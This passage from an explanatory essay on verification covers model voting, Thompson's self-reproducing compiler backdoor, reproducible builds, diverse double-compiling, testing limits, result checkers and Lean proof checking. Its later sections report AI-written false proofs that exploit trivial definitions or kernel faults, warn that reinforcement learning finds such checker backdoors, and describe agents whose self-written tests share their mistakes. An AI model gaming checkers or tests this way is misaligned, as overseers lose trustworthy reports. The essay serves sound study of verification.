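If the second model is clearly more accurate than the first, it is simplest to use it instead. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that letting another model overrule a weaker model's vote could improve the results, but did not establish an advantage over using the more accurate model alone. If the cheaper model has to do the main work, the stronger one is still the best checker. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier specifically to find false agreements, and it scored 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The more accurate kind of ordinary truth classifier scored 0.90 on the same claims.

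Voting makes more sense among models of similar accuracy. Chen took six such models and compared votes among three of them with votes among three answers from the best one. Votes among different models were 2.7 points more accurate on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers. On the maths questions the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

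A less accurate second model can also be useful, provided a person settles the disagreements. Suppose the pair with error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.3 checks 9,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones. The better model accepts 50 of the false claims, and the weaker one rejects about 25 of those. But if the weaker model also rejects 5% of the true claims, the person has to review about 475 claims to find the 25 errors. That much checking is worthwhile for medical advice but not for film recommendations.

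In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, disagreement exposed about 40% of the better classifier's errors, compared with half in this example. To find the figure for a particular pair of models, someone has to grade a sample of claims from the real task and count the false ones that both models accept. If both accept 2.5% of false claims, it takes about 400 false claims to find ten that both accept.

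## Rebuilding a program from its source and comparing the results

A programmer writes source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into an executable, the file that the computer runs. Someone who distrusts an executable can compile the source again and compare the two files. This is much easier than comparing two models' answers, because the files are either identical or not. But the new file also comes from a compiler, which somebody had to compile too, usually with an earlier version of the same compiler.

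### A fault that isn't in the source

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a compiler's executable can contain something that its source doesn't. His harmless example is \v, which C programmers write in text to get a vertical tab, a character that computers store as the number 11. To add \v to a C compiler whose source is also in C, a programmer first writes a rule that turns \v into 11 and compiles it. Once the new compiler is installed, the programmer can replace the 11 in the rule with \v. The source then defines \v as \v, which works because the installed compiler turns the second \v into 11. The number is now only in the executable, and each new executable gets it from the one before.

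Suppose the programmer had typed 12, the number of a different character. After the programmer replaces the 12 with \v, nothing in the source is wrong, and a careful reader would approve it. But every compiler that the installed copy builds from this source will still turn \v into 12.

Thompson used the same trick on purpose. He altered a compiler to add a secret password to the Unix login program and to put both alterations into any new copy of itself. He could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source, and they would still come back every time it was rebuilt. Karger and Schell had described the danger ten years earlier, in a security review of another operating system. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes it safe to use code from people you don't trust.

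### Compiling until the output stops changing

The widely used compiler GCC normally goes through three stages when someone builds it, according to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, a page of its manual:

1. The compiler already on the machine compiles the GCC source, which gives stage 1.
2. Stage 1 compiles the same source, which gives stage 2.
3. Stage 2 compiles it once more, which gives stage 3.

The builder can then compare stages 2 and 3. Stages 1 and 2 will usually differ because they were made by different compilers, which choose different instructions. But both stages come from the same source, so they should behave the same way, and the files they write (stages 2 and 3) should be identical.

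A mismatch means that something is wrong or that the output includes something changeable, such as the time. The manual's claim that the comparison "ensures that the compiler is running properly" is too strong. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, cites a theorem by Goerigk that the last two stages match if the source and the starting compiler are correct and compilation always gives the same output for the same input. But the last two stages can also match when the source or the starting compiler is wrong. If the starting compiler turns \v into 12, so do all three stages, and the comparison finds no difference.

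Thompson's alterations should pass for the same reason, although the version he built might have failed. *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes by thaliaarchi, reports that someone noticed the altered compiler because it grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, which would have made stages 2 and 3 differ. However, Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected the altered compiler.

An honest mistake in the source can also pass this comparison. Suppose a language has a squaring operator, and the compiler's source contains a rule that turns n² into n + n. If the compiler never squares anything itself, the rule has no effect on how it compiles its own source. Stages 2 and 3 will match, but both will compile a squaring program into one that returns 10 instead of 25 for an input of 5.

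The comparison might catch the mistake if the compiler itself squares numbers, for example to work out how much memory to reserve. Stage 1 would square them correctly because the old compiler built it, but stage 2 would not, so their output files could differ. In effect, the three-stage build tests a compiler on only one program, its own source.

### Separate builders, identical files

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source, instructions and build environment can produce a bit-for-bit identical file. The project aims to protect people who download executables instead of compiling programs themselves. If several separate parties rebuild a program and all get the published file, that file very probably came from the published source, without tampering on one builder's machine.

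Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons. *Kettle* (2026) mentions compilers that write the time into their output, tools that record full folder paths, and parallel jobs that finish in a different order each time. Programmers have to remove all of these causes before they can learn anything from a mismatch.

Some projects have largely managed to make their software reproducible. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the free operating system would block new packages that can't be reproduced and existing ones that stop being reproducible. A follow-up message, *Re* (Gevers, 2026), allowed for exceptions. About 98% of the packages that don't depend on the type of processor could already be reproduced, according to *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026).

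Rebuilt Python packages match the published versions far less often. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises work by Dietrich and colleagues, who studied 12,180 popular releases using two rebuilding tools. Only 15% of one tool's rebuilds and 19% of the other's were identical to the published package. Most of the differences seem harmless, because a program that ignores such differences accepted 60% and 79% of the rebuilds whose source matched.

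Programs can also stop being reproducible over time. Another group tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. They managed to rebuild 83%, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% of the total were still reproducible. Most of the failed rebuilds needed other software that was no longer available.

Everyone uses the same compiler because it is part of the build environment. If that compiler turns \v into 12, every builder gets the same faulty file. Unlike N-version programming, which relies on differences between the versions, this method deliberately removes differences between the builders. It also protects nobody unless people rebuild the program, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) found very few independent verifiers.

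### Starting from an unrelated compiler

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, can find the 12. It needs the suspect compiler A, A's source, and an unrelated compiler T for the same language. In the simplest case, where A was built by a compiler with the same source, the steps are:

1. A compiles its own source. If the result isn't identical to A, some part of the build is out of control, and there is no point in going on.
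2. T compiles A's source, which gives a new compiler, B.
3. B compiles A's source again, which gives C.
4. A trusted program compares C with A, bit for bit.

B's instructions are very different from A's because T generated them. But B should behave like A, since they share a source. Two compilers that behave alike should produce the same file when they compile the same program. In the example, T turns \v into 11, so B and C both contain 11. A contains 12, so the comparison fails.

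A match proves that A's executable corresponds to its source, provided that T compiles this source correctly, compilation always gives the same output for the same input, and the tools involved are sound. T can be slow and can even have faults, as long as the faults don't affect how it compiles this source. The proof covers only the copy tested. The 12 was in the source for just one version, so someone who reads only the versions before and after it will never see it. Wheeler therefore recommends repeating the procedure for every release.

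The wrong rule for squares passes this check as well, because it is in the source and therefore in A, B and C. The mistake has now passed through a three-stage build, any number of separate builders and an unrelated compiler, and the files matched every time. All three methods only compare files with each other, and none has an oracle that gives the correct square of 5. Repetition can show that a process is consistent and copies its source faithfully, but it can't show that the source is correct.

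This method does reveal some mistakes in the source, as Wheeler found when he tried it on tcc, a small C compiler. tcc had reproduced itself exactly, but the version that started from GCC came out different. He found two causes. One was a pair of unused bytes that tcc never set to a fixed value, and the other was a real fault in how tcc converted certain negative numbers from 8 bits to 32. tcc's own source used that conversion to decide when a short form of an instruction would do, so a tcc compiled by tcc sometimes chose a longer form than necessary. The fault, which was on tcc's own to-do list, was easy to miss because the longer form had the same effect. If tcc's source had not used the conversion, the comparison would not have revealed the fault.

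Wheeler then tested two small Lisp compilers, one of them deliberately corrupted. Both could reproduce themselves, but only the sound one passed diverse double-compiling. For a large example he used GCC 3.0.4, with Intel's compiler as T. The files didn't match at first, because GCC's build didn't work as its manual described. At stage 2, the build software reused the stage 1 copy of one library instead of recompiling it, because the copy was newer than its source. The result mixed code from two compilers. After Wheeler forced the build to recompile the library, the files were identical.

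The compilers T and A could both compile the source wrongly in the same way, and Wheeler accepts that Knight and Leveson's finding about shared failures applies here. He expects such matching errors to be rare in mature compilers, partly because these have already passed large sets of tests. The compilers also only have to compile this source correctly, while Knight and Leveson's anti-missile programs had to handle a million different inputs.

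### Whether a training run can be repeated

For a language model, the training data and code correspond roughly to the source, and the finished weights to the executable. Rebuilding the weights exactly is harder than rebuilding a program. Developers can record and reuse the random choices, such as the order of the examples. Rounding is more difficult to handle because it can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

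Neither order of addition is faulty, but training splits enormous sums among many processors, and the order can vary between runs. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in such tiny effects produce meaningfully different models, and a retrained model can fail on individual examples it used to get right. So a mismatch between two ordinary training runs doesn't indicate a mistake in either.

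The same problem affects finished models, which can give different answers to the same prompt even when they always pick the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that a graphics processor (GPU) gives identical bits every time it repeats the same multiplication on the same data. The main cause, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, is that the load on the server varies. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. A forum summary of the paper reports that one prompt run 1,000 times normally gave 80 different answers, but gave only one once the order of the additions was fixed.

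Fixing the order makes the computation slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that it initially reduced the model's throughput by about 61.5%, and that another team later cut the loss to about 34%. For training, *DASH* (2026) reports a loss of up to 37.9% and introduces a schedule that makes one of the affected steps up to 1.28 times as fast. *DASH* also describes exactly repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites the model DeepSeek-V4 as an example.

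Changing the hardware can alter the bits again. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) keeps the order of additions the same regardless of how many GPUs share the work. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) got identical bits from three generations of GPU, but only for one type of layer in the model.

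Repeating a model's training exactly would let an outsider confirm that its weights came from the data and code its developer disclosed. It would also reproduce any mistakes in that data and code, so if OpenAI had repeated the training behind ChatGPT's goblins bit for bit, the new model would have had the same goblins.

Diverse double-compiling doesn't work as well for AI models, because it relies on the second compiler leaving no trace in the final file, and a model that writes training data for another can leave one. In the experiments with number lists, a liking for cats sometimes passed to the student through data that never mentioned cats, much as the 12 passes through source code that doesn't contain it. Developers could have an unrelated model write the data instead, but the student's weights would then differ even if nothing was wrong, so developers would have to compare how the two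 students behave.

### A compiler written by AI agents

A C compiler written by AI agents in early 2026 was also compared by its behaviour. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000, without internet access. The compiler is written in Rust, which it can't read, so it can't compile itself and a three-stage build is impossible. Comparing its output with GCC's bit by bit would also be pointless, because the two compilers choose different instructions.

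At first the agents worked through existing compiler tests, each taking a different failure. This stopped working when they moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it was one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compiled the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the new compiler's share of the files. If it didn't, the agents gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again to narrow the search. This let each agent look for a different fault in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so testing each file by itself would not have been enough.

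The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM, was generally impressed by the code. But on ordinary PC processors, the compiler relies on GCC for one early part of the start-up code, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32. The demonstration video also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished executable, because the agents' own were still unreliable. The working kernel therefore partly reflects GCC's abilities. Carlini adds that new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before.

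A compiler like this might be useful as the T in diverse double-compiling. Wheeler lists finding a second compiler among the method's practical problems, and T doesn't need to be fast. But it would be less independent of GCC than its separate source suggests. The agents treated GCC's results as correct, so wherever GCC miscompiled part of the kernel but the kernel still worked, the comparison gave them no reason to make their own compiler do better.

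## What testing and result checking can establish

A single test with an input of 5 would reveal the wrong rule for squares, which rebuilding a compiler couldn't do. Results are harder to interpret when every test passes.

### What a run of passed tests is worth

Suppose a program fails on a share p of its inputs and a tester picks n inputs at random. The program passes every test with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often treat an outcome with a probability below 5% as too unlikely to put down to luck, so the tester looks for the failure rate at which a perfect run has exactly that probability:

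(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a program passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Cook (2010) derives this result, known as the rule of three, in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*. After 300 passed tests, for example, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This means that a program failing on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time, which isn't quite the same as a 95% chance that this particular program is so reliable. If nearly all the programs a team tests are bad, most of those that pass may still be bad.

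When Ron and colleagues repeated the anti-missile experiment, each program had to pass 200 tests, which gives a bound of 1.5% on its failure rate. The worst program that passed later failed on 1.05% of a million inputs, so the bound held but was too loose to be much use. The tests rejected four programs for wrong answers and passed 21 that later failed. The researchers would have needed about 7,200 tests for a 95% chance of exposing the fault with the wrong circle, which caused 419 failures in a million. For the 27 programs that never failed on the million inputs, the bound is three failures per million.

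All of this depends on the oracle, a reference program that the researchers had checked with 82 unit tests. If the reference program had used the wrong circle too, the faulty programs would have passed on those 419 inputs and the correct ones would have failed.

### Inputs in real use

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it runs. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

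A fault in Intel's Pentium chip shows that an error can be rare in random tests but frequent for some users. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) reports that five missing table entries caused one wrong result in about nine billion random double-precision divisions, or one every 75 minutes of non-stop dividing. A tester would need 27 billion random divisions, which would take nearly four hours, for a 95% chance of hitting the fault. But a user who repeatedly divided the same affected pair of numbers would get a wrong result every time.

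### Why testing can't show that failures are extremely rare

A common requirement for critical systems on passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

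*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

Testing faster than real time helps if the system receives inputs infrequently. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that gets one input a month needs only 16 days of testing, and one that gets an input a day needs 1.3 years. A flight-control system gets ten or more inputs a second, so it still needs 1.14 million years. Butler and Finelli add that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that somebody also has to check each answer.

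Littlewood and Strigini put the same limit in terms of what to expect next. For an observer with no other evidence, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours without failing with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Other evidence, such as the developer's record on similar projects, can raise these figures, but some researchers argue that it seldom raises them by much.

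Repairing each fault as it appears makes a program more reliable, but at a falling rate. In one military system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a program's perfect record before the repair is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

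Having several versions vote doesn't avoid the problem, because testers would have to show that the versions rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they failed independently, the vote would go wrong about three times in 100 million hours. But if two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and testers who took that as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

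The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. To show that an agent does something harmful in fewer than one job in a million, its developer would need about three million representative jobs without an incident, and a reliable way to spot incidents. OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra had a little over 54,000 coding tasks. Even if none had been flagged, the upper bound on the rate of harmful incidents would have been about one in 18,000. Further training changes the model, so the developer can't simply add the old test results to the new ones.

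### Checking one answer instead of the whole program

Often a user only needs to know whether one particular answer is right. *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), describes programs that give each answer along with a witness, a proof of its correctness that must be easy to check.

Suppose a camp leader uses a program to split children between two tents so that no two who have quarrelled share a tent. If the program finds a split, it lists who goes where, and a checker goes through the quarrels to see whether each pair is separated. If it reports that no split exists, it must name an odd number of children in a ring, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara have all quarrelled with one another, no split works because two of them must share a tent. The leader can check this without knowing how the program found the ring,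 or that such a ring always exists when the task is impossible.

A certifying program can still fail, but its checker rejects wrong answers. Because the checker doesn't need to know the right answer in advance, every use of the program is also a test. Mehlhorn and Näher, two of McConnell's co-authors, adopted the approach for LEDA, a library of algorithms, after finding a fault in one of its programs. By 2010 McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, though for some problems nobody had found an efficient one.

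### A random check of a matrix product

Some answers are easy to check even without a witness. Multiplying two tables of numbers, or matrices, with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check the result. Given matrices A and B and a claimed product C:

1. Pick a random column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
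3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two columns differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes only a million multiplications, so one round takes about three million.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a faulty program returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), steps 2 and 3 give (22, 50) and (22, 51), so the check catches the mistake. With r = (1, 0), both give (19, 43), and the check misses it. The check catches the mistake whenever the second entry of r is 1, which is half the time.

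A wrong product passes one round of this check at most half the time. If C is not equal to AB, then D = C − AB has a row with a nonzero entry d. Once every entry of r is chosen except the one that multiplies d, that row of Dr equals some number s if the remaining entry is 0, and s + d if it is 1. These can't both be zero, so at least one of the two equally likely choices reveals the error. Twenty rounds with fresh random columns therefore miss a wrong product with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. They take about 60 million multiplications, far fewer than a billion.

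Here the probability comes from the checker's own random choices, so the inputs don't have to resemble real use. The guarantee holds for every wrong product, even one designed to fool the check, as long as the checker picks r after receiving the product.

*Lecture 10*, a set of UC Davis course notes, describes a version that fills r with random numbers between 0 and 1, so that a single round almost always catches a mistake. On a real computer, rounding can make the two columns differ slightly even when the product is right. Wasserman and Blum's *Software reliability via run-time result-checking* looks at how to adapt checkers to such calculations.

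### Programs that check their own work

A checker can also run the program it is checking on other inputs and compare the answers, an idea Blum and Kannan (1995) developed in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. Their checker must, with high probability, accept if the program is right on every input and reject if the answer in question is wrong. If that answer is right but the program is wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject.

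The squaring program gives a simple example. For any whole numbers n and r,

(n + r)² + (n − r)² = 2n² + 2r²

To check the program's answer for 5, the checker picks a random r, say 3, and runs the program on 8, 2, 5 and 3. A correct program returns 64, 4, 25 and 9, and both sides come to 68. The program that computes n + n returns 16, 4, 10 and 6, so the left side is 20 and the right side 32. The checker has found a fault without squaring anything. (A program that returned 3n² would pass, so a full checker also needs a known square, such as 1² = 1.)

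The same equation can sometimes repair the answer. If the program is wrong only on 5, the checker can work out 5² from the other three answers as (64 + 4)/2 − 9 = 25. McConnell and colleagues describe a similar method for a program that adds most pairs of numbers correctly. The method splits one addition into three random ones, which are likely to avoid the pairs the program gets wrong.

A checker that worked out n × n would be a second program for the same job, and its author could also type a plus sign by mistake. Researchers therefore often require a checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem, so that it can't just solve the problem again. McConnell and colleagues care more about simplicity. They want checkers so simple that people can trust the code and understand why an accepted answer must be right. They note that Blum and Kannan allowed complicated checkers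 and assumed them to be correct.

### Results that are hard to find and easy to check

An AI system's error rate matters much less when its result is easy to check. In 2026 the AI model Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The conjecture is about polynomial formulas that move each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a formula describes how much it stretches the space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial formula can always undo the first.

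A single formula disproves the Jacobian conjecture if it has a constant, non-zero determinant and moves two different points to the same place, because it then has no inverse. Anyone can check this by calculating the determinant and putting the two points into the formula. In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that Fable's counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. The check is equally conclusive however many wrong formulas Fable may have tried first.

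If the conjecture had been true, mathematicians would have needed a proof, because no single example could have shown it. The results of most requests to an AI agent are even harder to check. A script that works on one computer may fail on another, and no short calculation can show that a summary of a contract includes everything important.

### When the same model writes the program and the tests

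Without such a check, a coding agent often writes its own tests. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a script that waits for a database to start and picks the database's name out of an address. Before finishing, the agent tested the script on an address with a port number. The test failed because the script mistook "db:5432", the computer's name and port, for the database's name. The agent then fixed the script.

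The test worked because the agent thought of an address with a port number. If it had overlooked port numbers, it would probably have left them out of both the script and the tests, and every test would have passed. In the same study, only about half of the solutions that passed an agent's own checks were right. That figure covers every kind of check, including looking through files, so it doesn't show how well the tests did by themselves.

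An agent's tests can also be based on the same misunderstanding as its program. Suppose an agent checks whether three points fit inside a circle of radius 6 by finding the circle that passes through all three. Its program will wrongly report that (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) don't fit, but will pass the test if the agent worked out the expected answer the same way. Passing two hundred such tests would not give the 1.5% bound either, because the agent chose the inputs itself and may have got the expected answers wrong.

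Requiring a program to give evidence for its answer makes the mistake easier to find. If it reports that the points fit, it can give the centre of a suitable circle, and a checker only has to measure the distance from that centre to each of the three points. If it reports that they don't fit, it has to prove this with either two points more than 12 apart or an acute triangle whose corners lie on a circle of radius greater than 6. These points meet neither condition. But if the agent also writes the checker, it may leave out the requirement that the triangle be acute and accept the large circle as proof.

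## Machine-checked proof, and whether a system can prove itself sound

An agent that writes its own checker can repeat its mistake in the checker. A *proof assistant*, such as Coq or Lean, provides the checker instead. A person or an AI system supplies a proof, and a program called the *kernel* checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. The same kernel checks every proof.

De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a set of slides by Lean's chief architect, gives a small example. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, the author supplies k = 1, and the kernel confirms that 2 × 1 + 1 is 3. If the author supplies k = 2, the sum comes to 5 and the kernel rejects the proof. A proof can also cover infinitely many cases. If n = 2k + 1, then

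n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

so the square of every odd number is odd. No number of tests could establish that.

This arrangement lets an unreliable author produce reliable results. If the kernel never accepts a wrong proof, every proof it accepts is right, even if the author rarely produces one. A model that gets 999 proofs in 1,000 wrong wastes a lot of computing time, but the one that passes is as good as a mathematician's. By contrast, solutions that passed an agent's own checks were often wrong, because those checks accepted many wrong ones.

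Machine-checked proof depends on a *trusted base*, the parts of the system that everyone assumes are correct and that nothing else in the system checks. Designers try to keep it small. Lean's kernel, for example, has a few thousand lines, while the proofs it checks can run to millions.

### A compression library with a proof

zlib is a widely used C library that compresses data and restores it. In early 2026, Claude converted it to Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes the experiment, which Kim Morrison ran at Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean:

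1. Claude wrote a readable version of the compression format in Lean.
2. That version passed the original library's tests.
3. Claude stated and proved theorems about it.
4. Work began on a faster version, with a proof that the two are equivalent. This was unfinished in February 2026.

The main theorem about the new library, lean-zip, is

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and all data smaller than 1024³ bytes, or about a gigabyte. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than two billion digits, so testing them all is out of the question. De Moura explains that the size limit has nothing to do with compression. Claude needed some limit to get its proof through and picked one that worked, and a human engineer would probably have removed it.

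Claude had no special training in proving theorems, and Morrison gave it little guidance. De Moura's slides describe a second project, in which ten agents built a small programming language called Radix in one weekend and proved 52 theorems about it, with de Moura writing none of the code.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

The main theorem of lean-zip does not require the compressed data to be smaller. It would still hold if compress and decompress both returned their input unchanged. Other evidence, such as the tests from the original library, rules out that possibility.

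An author who wants a proof accepted can exploit this gap, intentionally or not. In July 2025, members of Lean's forum examined an AI-written "proof" of a famous conjecture. The file had 32 errors and relied on 2 being at most 3/2, so Lean would have rejected it (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). One member recalled other AI-written proofs that had merely stated a trivial definition. Those are harder to reject automatically, because Lean's kernel accepts any valid proof, even of something uninteresting.

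A proof might not expose the mistake with the wrong circle either. Suppose an agent wrongly defines three points as fitting if the circle through all three has a radius of at most r. It can then prove that its program applies this definition correctly, and the kernel will accept the proof.

De Moura argues that proofs expose wrong assumptions that tests miss, because the author has to state every assumption. Lean exposed one in a paper by Terence Tao. A step needed n to be greater than 3, but Tao had assumed only that n was greater than 2. Lean could not complete the step, and Tao added a footnote to the published paper. Lean caught this error because the proof failed without the missing assumption, but it would not catch the wrong circle, because that proof succeeds.

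A specification is easier to get right if it is a simple program. To specify squaring, someone could write a slow program that adds up n copies of n, then ask an AI system for a fast program and a proof that the two always agree. A program that computes n + n would fail. In an example from de Moura's slides, the specification was a three-line function, and an AI system returned 70 lines of faster code and proof. The user has to read only the three lines, but de Moura thinks humans will still have to confirm that a formal statement expresses what people meant.

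Experts' formal work can also contain errors. De Moura reports that a group using Veil, a verification tool built on Lean, found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification of Rabia, a method for making networked computers agree. Two other tools had not detected it.

### Faults around the proved code

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code had been proved correct and give up early, then told Claude to look for faults. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of altered inputs. They ran lean-zip more than 105 million times in about 19 hours.

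They found two faults, both outside the proved code. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. It used a size stated in the file without checking it, so it could run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on for jobs such as reserving memory. Sometimes the runtime reserved too little memory and then wrote past the end of it. This fault was in every version of Lean up to that time, so it may have affected many programs besides lean-zip.

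The clean result for the proved code is encouraging, but it can't be credited entirely to the theorem. The fuzzers tested for crashes and memory misuse, which Lean's design makes rare even in programs without proofs. They did not thoroughly test whether the restored data matched the original, which is what the theorem guarantees.

The same pattern had appeared in CompCert, a C compiler. CSmith, a testing project that Yang and others published in 2011, found faults in the unproved part that reads the source code, but none in the proved optimising stages.

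A user can also enlarge the trusted base without meaning to. To save time, a Lean proof can run compiled code and accept the answer, which means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. In Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a security company describes a function for handling text that gave one result according to its logical definition and another when compiled. The two results contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the company could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. (Anthropic's genuine formal proof takes 13 million.)

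The kernel was not at fault. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, and the list for this proof included an extra one about compiled code. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers repaired the dangerous part about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A fault in the kernel is more serious, because it can let through a false proof that uses no suspicious assumptions. Lean had such a case in July 2026, concerning the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 5, for example, this gives 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

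On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. The disproof was false and relied on a fault in Lean's kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported the fault. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour later, according to de Moura's postmortem, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The corrected version, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), is also dated 28 July.

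The kernel had failed to check one part of certain unusual definitions. Lean's ordinary interface does check it, so someone writing a proof in the normal way would not have run into the fault. The logical rules were sound, and the mistake was in the program that applies them.

People who don't trust a proof's author can run the proof through a second kernel. The main one for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have the fault in Lean's kernel, but a week-old version of it also accepted the Collatz disproof because of an unrelated fault. Jeremy Chen had already reported that fault, and nanoda's current version no longer had it. Lean's kernel skipped part of the disproof, and the old nanoda wrongly accepted that part.

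Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both faults were discovered in the same month because models had become good enough to find them.

Separately written programs can share faults, but these two checkers had different faults, and a single proof still got past both. Two kernels are a strong safeguard against honest mistakes, because a wrong proof would rarely get past both by accident. But someone searching for a false proof that passes needs to find only one, however rare such proofs are, and can exploit a different fault in each kernel.

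If the searcher is a model in training and accepted proofs earn a reward, training reinforces any false proof that gets through, just as it reinforces a program that passes faulty tests. The July case supports a warning from Tao, quoted in the March slides, that proof assistants must have no backdoors because reinforcement learning is "just so good at finding these backdoors". De Moura's essay of February 2026 had claimed that a proof can't be gamed, because it covers every input.

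### Whether finding so many faults is good news

One fault came just before the Collatz case, and more followed it. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), released on 22 July, fixed a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The release notes for Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, list twelve improvements to the kernel's soundness and robustness. At least five of these fixed faults that could let the kernel accept a false proof, including the two from July.

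Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) followed eleven days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used the company's internal models to find another fault, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different false proofs that exploited it. nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof based on a further fault, which it shared with the official kernel. A third checker, lean4lean, apparently lacks that shared fault, but it did have the Collatz one because the relevant part of its code was ported from the official kernel.

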